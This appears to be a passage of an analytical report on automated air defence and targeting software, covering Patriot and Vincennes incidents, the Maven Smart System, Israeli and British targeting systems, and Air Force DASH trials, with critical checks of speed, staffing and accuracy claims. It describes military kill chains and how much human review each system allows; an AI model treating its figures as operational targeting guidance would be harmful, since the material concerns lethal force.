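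After the second shootdown, the first remedy was to bar Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force specifically authorised it. Patriot launched nothing more in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned whether permission would have come in time. Hawley, writing in 2017 when the Air Force still held that authority, thought there was often too little time to get permission.

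The Army later increased oversight of the decision to fire. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But training did not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those in Iraq, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear whether the errors became rarer.

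Hawley is also sceptical of formal requirements for human control. For about 20 years, US air and missile defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet it by putting a person at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### How much the lack of time explains

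Hawley does not want to return to manual control. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who approve each shot may be overwhelmed, and those who trust the automation too little may stop it from firing when it should. The Defense Science Board likewise accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic procedures whose use in Iraq it criticised.

One answer is to match the mode to the threat. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the time an incoming threat allows among the steps of the kill chain. In their simulations, people made the decisions in the low-stress case, AI assisted them in two moderate cases, and software decided alone in the high-stress case. However, they left the timing of human decisions for future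 work, and a commander would need good figures on that timing to know when to switch modes.

Lack of time is a better argument for automating the launch than for accepting a doubtful identification. Aboard the Vincennes, just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and, by Crist's estimate, had less than one for the final decision. Yet his adviser needed only a glance to check the altitude. Staff can take other precautions days earlier, so that they take no time during an engagement, such as giving ships current airline schedules, which US ships in the Gulf lacked, or setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board proposed for Patriot.

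An attack that mixes missiles and aircraft, which the Defense Science Board expected in future wars, is harder to handle because the crew could not choose one mode for the whole battle. It might have to supervise the shots against missiles while approving each shot against an aircraft, and it would depend on the software to tell the two apart.

### What the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit want from AI

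The Army is trying to make its batteries less isolated with the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that connects sensors and effectors. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* gives the system's principle as "any sensor, best weapon".

The Army also wants fewer people at the consoles. Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, explained the plan in an interview for Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Golden Dome is the planned missile defence of the US homeland. The Army would first list everything operators do at each terminal of the new network, then identify the data behind each action, write down the rules a person uses to decide, and turn those rules into software. At certain trigger points, the software would have to detect that it lacked the authority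 to decide and return the decision to a person.

The trigger points have two weaknesses. The software may not recognise a case that needs a person, as when Patriot mistook interference for a missile. Even when it does recognise one, the operator may have had little to do for hours. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people in this position are slower to notice a problem and take over, and that they may lose their skills.

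By October 2025 Lozano was asking industry to close the gap between what the Army wanted and what existed. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that language models could not yet reason spatially or follow a battle in real time well enough to give a soldier a usable plan. Models have improved greatly since then, so that assessment may be out of date. The article also reported that it is difficult to bring commanders up to date when they have left the monitoring to AI, a problem that better models may not solve. In the near term, Lozano expected to keep people in the loop, though fewer of them and for less of their time.

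According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in February 2026 for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles. It plans to demonstrate them in orbit within two years.

A second request, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (deadline 24 September 2026), is for software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports. According to the request, existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together, track emerging threats and keep models of enemy weapons up to date. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Each result must come with its sources, its reasoning and a confidence score, which neither the Vincennes adviser nor the Patriot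 crews had. The request sets figures for speed and data volume but not for how often the software may misidentify an object. The software's alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, with a person supervising, and in a fully automated process.

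## The Maven Smart System and the smaller targeting cell

Aegis and Patriot crews assign their own interceptors to incoming threats, but the staff hunting the truck-mounted launcher have a wider choice of effectors, and the facts they need are on different screens. The US military's main software for this task is the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform from the data company Palantir that tracks a target from the first detection to the damage check. Its supporters say it lets about 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

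The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, using computer vision. Drones recorded more than analysts could watch, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* mentions footage that nobody reviewed. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner. The project's first director, Marine Col. Drew Cukor, wanted more than labels on a video. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, says he imagined a digital map where a user could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and attack that location.

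### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose the launcher leaves the wood while the staff are using the Maven Smart System. A vision model scans the drone's video and draws a yellow box around the vehicle. An operator checks the box against the image and any radar data or intercepted signals from the same spot, then confirms or corrects the label. The vehicle then appears on a target board called the Target Workbench, where operators approve or reject targets and rank them by priority, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarizes Manson's reporting.

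Next the operator selects the launcher and compares the effectors nearby. The recommender proposes and ranks them. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls it the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the factors, and Sandboxx adds the most suitable munition. The operator picks an effector, orders the strike and watches the result through sensors on the same screen.

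Much of this account comes from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which leave out a good deal. A real strike also needs legal checks and a commander's approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the software passes a strike request up the chain of command. It is also the main public source on how the Army developed the system.

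| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scans video and images and marks possible targets | Choose which algorithms to run |
| Confirm | Shows other data from the same place | Decide whether the label is right |
| Add to the target board | Passes the target's data to the next user | Approve or reject the target and set its priority |
| Match | Ranks the available effectors | Select one |
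| Order | Transmits the order to the unit | Give the order |
| Assess | Shows sensor images and stores damage reports | Judge whether the attack worked |

The system gathers information continuously, as an agent pipeline does, but in the demonstrations it ranks effectors only after a person selects a target. By March 2026 it did more of the planning. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it identified the best-placed unit and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Palantir has also added language-model tools.

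In the demonstrations, the user deals with one target at a time. The officer in the two-target example missed the better plan by working the same way. If the fielded recommender also works target by target, the operator has to notice when two targets compete for the same effector. CSIS gives the factors but not their weights, so an outsider can't tell how the software weighs flying time against fuel. The fighters' fuel now appears beside the target, but a colonel's promise to lend the fighters to someone else appears only if somebody enters it.

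### Where the time went

Stanley said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. By September he was putting the number at "six, eight, ten", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The number probably varied between headquarters.

Cukor estimated in an interview that analysts under the old arrangement spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The figure did not come from a time study, but it is useful for working out what better software could gain. In a 100-minute job, gathering data would take 97 minutes. Software that cut this to seven minutes would make the whole job ten times faster and still leave the analyst three minutes to think. If gathering took no time at all, the job would be about 33 times faster, and any further gain would have to come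 from shortening the analysis.

CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment. That is plausible where the speed gain comes from data collection, but CSIS cites no comparison of errors before and after the system was introduced.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The Army developed the targeting side of the system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice, has run the series since 2020. Participants practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, selecting the lawful ones, setting priorities, assigning firing units and shooting. They start with simulations and work up to live rounds against practice targets. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software and soldiers tried it in the next exercise. At least 21 companies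 took part.

In an early live test in 2020, a program scanned satellite images and suggested an old tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, the system sent an order to a rocket launcher, and the rocket destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduces this account from a 2024 Bloomberg feature. C4ISRNET describes the first Scarlet Dragon, in late 2020, as a search for an inflatable tank in the open, with a Marine missile system receiving the data. Both tests showed that the connections worked, but the targets were very easy.

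Officers claimed that targeting was faster in later exercises. In October 2021 the corps took one hour to make a decision that could take five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of remarks by Col. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer in charge of the corps's AI targeting. In May 2025 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image recognition, said that one targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. Neither officer gave the number of trials or mistakes.

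### Thirty, eighty and a thousand an hour

One officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The figure is his own estimate, and it counts sign-offs whether or not they were correct. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The hourly rate doesn't show whether an operator works that quickly because the detections are obviously right or because of automation bias.

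Probasco reports that Army leaders want a much higher rate of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing else, they would each have 72 seconds per decision. Reaching that rate would take 13 people signing off targets without a break at the officer's faster pace, or 34 at his slower pace. Sandboxx presents 1,000 nominations an hour as something the system can already do, but Probasco describes the rate only as a goal.

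In 2022 the corps used Maven to find possible targets in Ukraine and passed them to the Ukrainians, who decided whether to fire. It called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was in the fight. On some days it passed on 70, and on its busiest day 267, or about 11 an hour over 24 hours. Stanley said at a conference that US forces in the Iran war struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages 14 an hour for the entire force. Neither count includes the objects that people looked at and dismissed, so people made more decisions than these figures show, though nobody has said how many more.

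### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim for the system is that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which benefited from more than 2,000 staff. She wrote that the 2003 cell was widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

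In her passage on the result, Probasco doesn't say how the two cells' performance was measured or who evaluated it. The measure might be targets per day, minutes per target or hits per shot. CSET's summary of the study uses the term "artillery firing efficiency" without defining it. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, without attributing their remarks, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had built or used the system, so they knew it well but also had reason to view it favorably. The team set out to explain how the Army got the software built and deliberately left out operational details.

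A bigger problem with the 2003 figure of 2,000 is that it seems to count the staff of the whole air operations center. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a collection of statistics from the campaign, puts the center's staff at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. Orban, an Air Force public affairs sergeant who visited the center's cell for urgent targets during the war, describes that cell in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* as a 25-person team. If the 2,000 does cover the whole center, most of those people were running the rest of the air campaign, including its tankers, airspace, weather forecasts and search and rescue.

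The saving would be five people if only the two cells were compared. That understates Maven's saving, because the 25 relied on intelligence that others had prepared and had to work with other planners in the center before any attack could go ahead. But the corps's 20 also had outside help, including from satellite operators and software companies. A fair comparison would count everyone who contributed to a target in both cases, and no public account does this.

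The 2003 cell already used software, the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, which had completed trials the year before. Orban watched an officer click on a mobile radar near Baghdad and call up satellite photos, maps, lists of airborne aircraft and inventories of weapons. One officer recalled getting support to special operations teams within two or three minutes.

The cell's output was modest by the standards of 2026. In 720 hours, the U.S. Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category it limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets, or just over one mission an hour in total. The corps could have matched that volume without working very fast. Matching the cell's speed against real targets that were trying to hide would be a much greater achievement, but an exercise can't show that, because the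 corps fired at practice targets on its own side's ranges, where a wrong choice killed nobody.

Cukor's percentages are another reason for doubt. Going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold saving, but even perfect data collection would account for only a 33-fold saving, so the corps would also have had to cut analysis time by two thirds.

The claim has grown simpler as people have repeated it. Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). In Sandboxx's account, a Palantir architect describes the 2,000 as intelligence officers. A 2026 CSET report says a 20-person team accomplished what had required a team of 2,000. O'Callaghan, who knows the exercises best, has made a smaller claim. He said on a podcast that, with the system, planning a campaign as large as the Iraq war took a tenth of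 the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. Planning an operation is a different task from hitting urgent targets, but a tenfold reduction in staff is at least consistent with Cukor's account of where the time went.

### How often the detections were right

The people in a smaller cell depend more on the yellow boxes. Project Maven's first algorithms went to special operations forces in Somalia in 2017, who found them useless and disconnected them. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

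By 2024 the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Results were worse outside deserts. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, cites models that were right 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 percent in the Philippines. At the start of the war in Ukraine, the algorithms had not learned to deal with snow or tanks, so the team collected new images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

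Those accuracy figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved, and the military has had years of new images to train on. But the 2026 accounts by CSIS, Defense One and Harper give the numbers of users, systems and targets, and no newer accuracy figures.

A single accuracy percentage would not be enough, because it doesn't separate false detections from missed objects. An operator can reject a yellow box that the software has drawn around a farm truck, but a launcher the software misses never reaches the confirmation step. In a cell of 20 people, there may be nobody watching the raw video who could spot it.

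### From one corps to every command

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or field, and every armed service now use the system. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference where Stanley spoke that the Pentagon had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to all authorised personnel in the units it covers, from the smallest to the largest. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

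On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He wrote that this would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He also moved the system under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. By November that office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, as Vincent (2026) described in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

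Feinberg's memo makes AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of CJADC2, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for directing fires. In April 2025, Congress's auditors had found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and did not track progress toward specific goals. User growth can't substitute for either, because the number of accounts doesn't show whether people choose better targets or effectors.

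In September 2026 Stanley described uses beyond targeting, including logistics, unit readiness, supply chains and budgets. The Iran war had shown that planners needed to forecast munitions stocks 90 days ahead. Such a forecast could also help the recommender, because staff could use it to set the penalty for using a scarce effector.

### An eight-hour course

In March 2026 Army instructors at Fort Leavenworth were developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate Maven, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. The Army's staff college planned to add Maven to its core curriculum for mid-career officers, and a separate course would teach people to build their own tools on the platform with little or no code. The official in charge of the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that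 it had to deliver training as quickly as possible.

Training was limited before Maven, too. Only about 43 percent of the people in the 2003 air operations center had formal training for work there. But Hawley's study of Patriot crews found that operators need to learn when the software is likely to be wrong, and Stenson describes the eight-hour course as practical instruction in using Maven to help commanders decide faster. During the Scarlet Dragon series, soldiers who had used the system in repeated exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. A soldier who has just finished a one-day course is less likely to notice such a problem and may not have a developer to contact.

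## Israeli and British systems that assign targets to units

In the public demonstrations of Maven, the user chooses a weapon for one target at a time. The Israeli air force has software that plans a whole raid at once, and the Israeli army has ordered a system that distributes targets within a battalion. Britain is building a network to do similar work across all its forces. The systems differ in what people approve, and someone who approves a whole raid plan has less chance to examine each strike than someone who approves a single shot.

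### Fire Factory and the raid plan

In July 2023 Israeli officials described two programs to Bloomberg. One recommends targets for air strikes. The other, Fire Factory, plans raids on targets the military has already approved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), Fire Factory calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. It therefore combines weapon-target assignment with scheduling. Press investigations summarised by Sylvia (2025) link target generation to two other Israeli systems, Gospel for fixed sites such as buildings and Lavender for people.

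An Israeli military official told Bloomberg that operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans, according to the version of the report in The Japan Times (2023). The claim about time saved also comes from the military. Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023) quotes a Colonel Uri, head of the military's digital transformation unit, as saying that work that used to take hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". He did not say how large a plan this referred to.

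If a single reviewer has ten minutes to check a plan with 100 assignments, that leaves six seconds for each. With 1,000 assignments, it leaves 0.6 seconds. Several reviewers could divide the plan, but an officer working alone could only check the plan as a whole and look closely at a few doubtful assignments.

Approving a target does not settle the risk to civilians, because that risk also depends on the weapon, and Fire Factory calculates the munitions after the military has approved the target. Israel may partly deal with this in advance. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (2026) reports that Israeli planners preparing for the 2026 war on Iran had a bank of thousands of targets and the munitions needed for each. An officer who sees the target and the munition together can judge both, but someone has to judge the pair again if the planning software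 later substitutes a different bomb because the first type has run short.

An approval can also go out of date. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building it once used and families had moved in. The military rechecked its targets periodically, but not often enough. Software that assigns weapons to approved targets would still include such a building, and the officer reviewing the plan would see only that someone had approved it.

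Rejecting part of a plan is difficult because the assignments depend on each other. In the earlier example with two targets, the best plan sent effector 1 to B and effector 2 to A, and scored 15.2. If the officer objects to using effector 1 against B and deletes that assignment, the remaining attack scores 8. If the software solves the problem again without that pairing, it finds the plan that scores 10.8. A reviewer with only a few minutes therefore needs a quick way to rerun the calculation. Without one, the reviewer may be tempted to accept a doubtful assignment to keep the rest of the plan.

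### Fire Weaver and the single shot

Fire Weaver, which works much closer to the fighting, connects the sensors and weapons of ground units, and its software assigns each target to a weapon. The Israeli arms company Rafael developed it with the army and the defence ministry's research directorate, and announced an Israeli order in February 2020. According to Army Technology, Rafael says the choice of weapon depends on line of sight, remaining ammunition and other factors.

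Fire Weaver, a fire control system ordered by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), proposes which unit should engage a target. Suppose a soldier's sensor detects an anti-tank team at a window. If a wall blocks the nearest tank's shot and the next tank has no suitable rounds left, the software proposes a third tank two streets away. Cranny-Evans reports in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that a battalion command post must approve the engagement. According to a Rafael representative, the operators of the sensor and the weapon must also both agree before the weapon fires. He said the sequence takes five seconds because nobody has to talk over the radio. It is unclear whether those five seconds include the battalion's approval.

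Two people's agreement is a stronger safeguard if they check different things. If each would miss a wrong target one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if the tank gunner can see only the picture and label that the sensor operator sent, the pair will do little better than the sensor operator alone. Five seconds is long enough to glance at a console, which the Vincennes adviser didn't do, but not to ask a question and get an answer.

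The company expected a first armoured brigade to use Fire Weaver within the year. Defense Update gave the date as 2022, after a demonstration in a 2018 battalion exercise. The five-second figure comes from the company, which gave no error rate or description of the test.

### Planning the strikes on Iran

More recent accounts of Israeli strike planning describe a system called Loham. It links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* (2026), an interview with Col. Rotem Bashi, who commands Matzpen, the unit that develops the general staff's command software. The air force first used Loham in the June 2025 war with Iran and relied on it again in 2026. Once planners finish a mission in Loham, the mission goes to the pilot. Neither Ynet nor The Jerusalem Post, which also interviewed Bashi, mentions Fire Factory,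 so Loham may be its successor or a separate program.

A companion system, Gantt-IT, handles timing. It helps prevent air strikes on places where Israeli troops are present and attacks by two units on the same objective at once. Staff used to sort out such conflicts by phone, much as liaison officers do in an American air operations center. Bashi told The Jerusalem Post that gathering certain data for operational decisions used to take days and now takes hours, or in some cases minutes. He was describing his own unit's products, and his comparison covers only data gathering, not the rest of the process leading to a strike.

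Bashi also listed the stages of an attack: intelligence finds a target, the operations staff plan the strike, someone approves it, and the aircraft attack. According to Ynet's *The first AI war*, the military says senior officers review every target individually. The Economist likewise found that people in the Israeli and American forces approve each target, except in extreme cases such as air defence against many incoming missiles.

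The pace of the war does not rule out a five-minute review of each target. *Seconds that save lives* reports more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or about 1,000 a day, though the figure may include American strikes. Reviewing that many would take about 83 hours of work a day, or 11 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. There is no public information on whether Israel assigned that many officers or how long they spent on each target.

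Some of the software may now start tasks without a user's command. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that a senior Israeli officer said the military already uses AI agents in systems it would not name. He didn't say whether any of these agents assign weapons.

### Asgard in Estonia

The British Army's Project Asgard is a set of digital tools for finding and attacking targets at longer range. Its first major component is the Dismounted Data System, which uses AI and new communications equipment to speed up soldiers' decisions. The government announced the project in October 2024, awarded contracts in January 2025 and had a prototype in NATO's Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia four months later, according to DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation.

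DE&S claims that decisions that once took hours took minutes with Asgard. Gen. Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in June 2025 that the British brigade in Estonia could act "ten times faster and ten times further" than the year before (Army Technology, 2025). Both claims come from the organisations that bought and use the system. Neither gives a starting time, a finishing time or the number of attempts, so "minutes" could mean two or 50. James Gavin, whose innovation team at the Ministry of Defence helped deliver the system, credited Asgard with "doubling the Army's lethality" but did not define lethality.

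The official account of the trial omits which sensors and weapons the prototype connected and who approved the simulated attacks. A tenfold gain could come from faster messages between a drone crew and an artillery unit, from software that chose the weapon, or from leaving out a level of command, which would change how much human checking takes place.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Asgard is one part of the Digital Targeting Web, which Britain announced in May 2025 with more than £1 billion in funding. The web connects systems that the ministry sorts into sensors, "deciders" and effectors. In the ministry's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it (*UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, 2025). The Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force are also contributing projects.

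POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, a warship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and shoots some of them down. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby jet to destroy them. The base's air defences prepare in case the jet fails. In the second, a ground radar detects what may be a tank. The system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. Once the drone confirms the tank's position, the system matches it to the best weapon nearby, which might be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

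The drone attack shows that even a process that takes minutes may be too slow. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes. If the jet needs six of those minutes to reach it, the headquarters has four to confirm the threat and give the order, so a process that takes five minutes is too slow.

The web's delivery dates have slipped, or at least what is due by them has changed. In 2025 DE&S wrote that Britain would fully deliver the web by 2027. That December, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that there was no target date for full implementation (*Military Intelligence*, 2025). The ministry would deliver the first elements in 2026, and in January Pollard (2026) described these as the digitisation of selected targeting processes. Later that month he said the ministry was still working towards a wider web by 2027 and was setting up an office to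 coordinate it.

*The Defence Investment Plan*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2026, allocates £1.8 billion to the web up to the 2029/30 financial year. It lists "full operating capability" among the investments for 2030 to 2035. That investment depends on later decisions, since the ministry now marks the plan as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that the UK Commando Force tested the first version of the targeting web in Norway and that an upgrade is due by the end of 2026. In May, hundreds of soldiers used the web as part of Asgard in Exercise Arrcade Strike. The timing fits the Army's earlier plan to try Asgard that spring with a corps, a formation of 20,000 to 45,000 people.

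It is less certain that an Army user will soon be able to call on a Navy or Air Force weapon. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that each service develops its own targeting tools, while the command that leads the web has limited power to compel them. It also criticised the lack of measurable goals. By November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found strong foundations but also gaps, and recommended exercises at realistic scale to test whether data passes between the services. The web must also work with allies, including NATO, which has bought its own version of Maven. The UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament in July 2026 that this was a core design requirement, but set no single date for it.

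### A plan, an order or a shot

| System | What a person approves | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Fire Factory | Each target, then the raid plan | Israeli military official |
| Loham | Each target, then the planned attack | Israeli military |
| Fire Weaver | Each engagement | Janes and a Rafael representative |
| Asgard | Not stated for the Estonian trial | DE&S |
| Digital Targeting Web | An order against a group of drones, in an invented case | POST |

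POST describes British policy as "meaningful human control", which includes human responsibility and accountability. This description leaves open how much a single approval may cover. In the island example, people at the headquarters confirm one threat and order the jet to destroy all the remaining drones, so one decision covers several shots. The tank example ends after the system finds a weapon, before anyone orders that weapon to fire.

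Whether commanders approve a whole plan or a single shot therefore depends mainly on the kind of target, not the country. Israel does both. An air force preparing a raid days ahead can review targets one by one and then approve a plan, while a battalion that spots an anti-tank team has to decide on that team alone. Britain wants one web to handle both situations, so it will probably need both kinds of approval, but its published examples cover only urgent threats.

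The two kinds can also overlap. Bashi told The Jerusalem Post that Matzpen's software helped the air force change plans quickly during the war, for instance by rerouting an aircraft to concentrate on some targets more than others. An aircraft in flight may then attack a target that the approved plan had assigned to another crew with a different bomb. Officers have approved the target and the original plan, but not necessarily the new pairing, and Bashi didn't say who checks it.

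## The Air Force experiments of 2025 on matching effectors

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers worked through simulated combat by hand and then with software that programmers had written during the trial. These trials are the closest public comparison of manual and machine matching, although the public figures come from press releases and interviews, which sometimes disagree. Israeli and British officials say that software has turned hours of work into minutes, but they haven't published the tests behind those claims.

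### Thirteen decisions

Each sprint tested one function of the Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into decisions and lists the information each one needs. Col. Jonathan Zall's team began building the model in January 2022. The first version divided battle management into 13 functions, such as searching an area and applying priorities, according to *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. By 2025 the model had 52 functions, and the other 39 covered command, planning and analysis, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

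The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the first sprint, treats the model as a description of the decisions, and developers write software to make them. The results below therefore measure the developers' software rather than the model. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presents the model itself as AI.

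The three sprints covered three linked functions out of the 13. The first is deciding whether an object is worth acting on and how, the second is finding effectors for that action, and the third is building a full plan. Dividing the work this way lets observers time each decision separately and see where an error began. But people don't necessarily work in that order. An officer may decide that a launcher is worth attacking partly because two fighters are nearby.

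Brown writes in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* that Zall wants to identify which decisions suit machines and which need people. That requires measuring how well people make each decision alone.

### From a stopwatch to a two-week sprint

In December 2022, the Shadow Operations Center at Nellis Air Force Base, the Air Force's laboratory for this work, began measuring how people match effectors. Observers sat beside operators and timed them on an older system. Other operators then worked through the same scenario on newer technology. Tina Hicks, the analyst in charge, said in AFCEA's *Figuring Out the Human Side of Command and Control* that four people might do the same task in four ways, and called some comparisons "apples-to-pears".

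A trial in December 2023 added a control group that used different software. The trial measured speed, quality and the operators' confidence, but the Air Force public affairs article *US, allies and partners integrate for dynamic targeting kill-chain automation experiments* (Henley, 2024) gives no results.

In a DASH sprint, battle managers first run through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, while programmers watch. The programmers then write software, test it in more simulated runs and revise it based on the battle managers' comments. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) quotes the lab's commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, as saying the aim was to show whether the process had improved, not which company was better.

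Battle managers who take part in both the first and last runs have up to two weeks of practice in between, so they may be faster at the end because they know the simulation better. A final run without the software helps to show how much of the gain came from practice. The second sprint ended with one, in which teams without the software competed against teams that had it, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. No such run appears in the published accounts of the first and third sprints.

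### DASH 1: what could be done about an object

The first sprint, in spring 2025, tested a function called "Perceive Actionable Entity". It works out which actions are possible, desirable and permissible, when they could happen and whether any conflict. For the missile launcher, the software might propose destroying it, jamming its radar, or leaving it alone for ten minutes to see where it goes. Each proposal would come with a time window and the applicable rules of engagement. The object could also be friendly, such as an aircraft that needs fuel.

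Four company teams and one team of Air Force programmers took part, with battle managers from the United States and Canada. The schedule in the U.S. Air Force notice left six working days for programming. The last scenario was similar to the first but not identical, so the crews couldn't repeat their earlier answers. One scenario may have been easier than the other.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes results from Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the software. Crews using it took one-seventh as long, on average, to make a decision. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did without it and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

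The phrase "on par" could mean the same error rate or the same number of errors. Suppose people working alone gave ten answers, eight of them valid, and the software gave three times as many valid answers. At the same error rate, six of the software's 30 answers would be wrong, and the battle manager would have three times as many mistakes to find. With the same number of errors, two of its 26 answers would be wrong, no more than before.

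### DASH 2: which effector to use

The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt most directly with weapon-to-target matching. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software for the function "Match Effectors". The solicitation, which BidNet Direct reproduces, defines this as finding the units or weapons that "potentially can and may" achieve an effect and ordering the matches, so the software has to check permission as well as ability.

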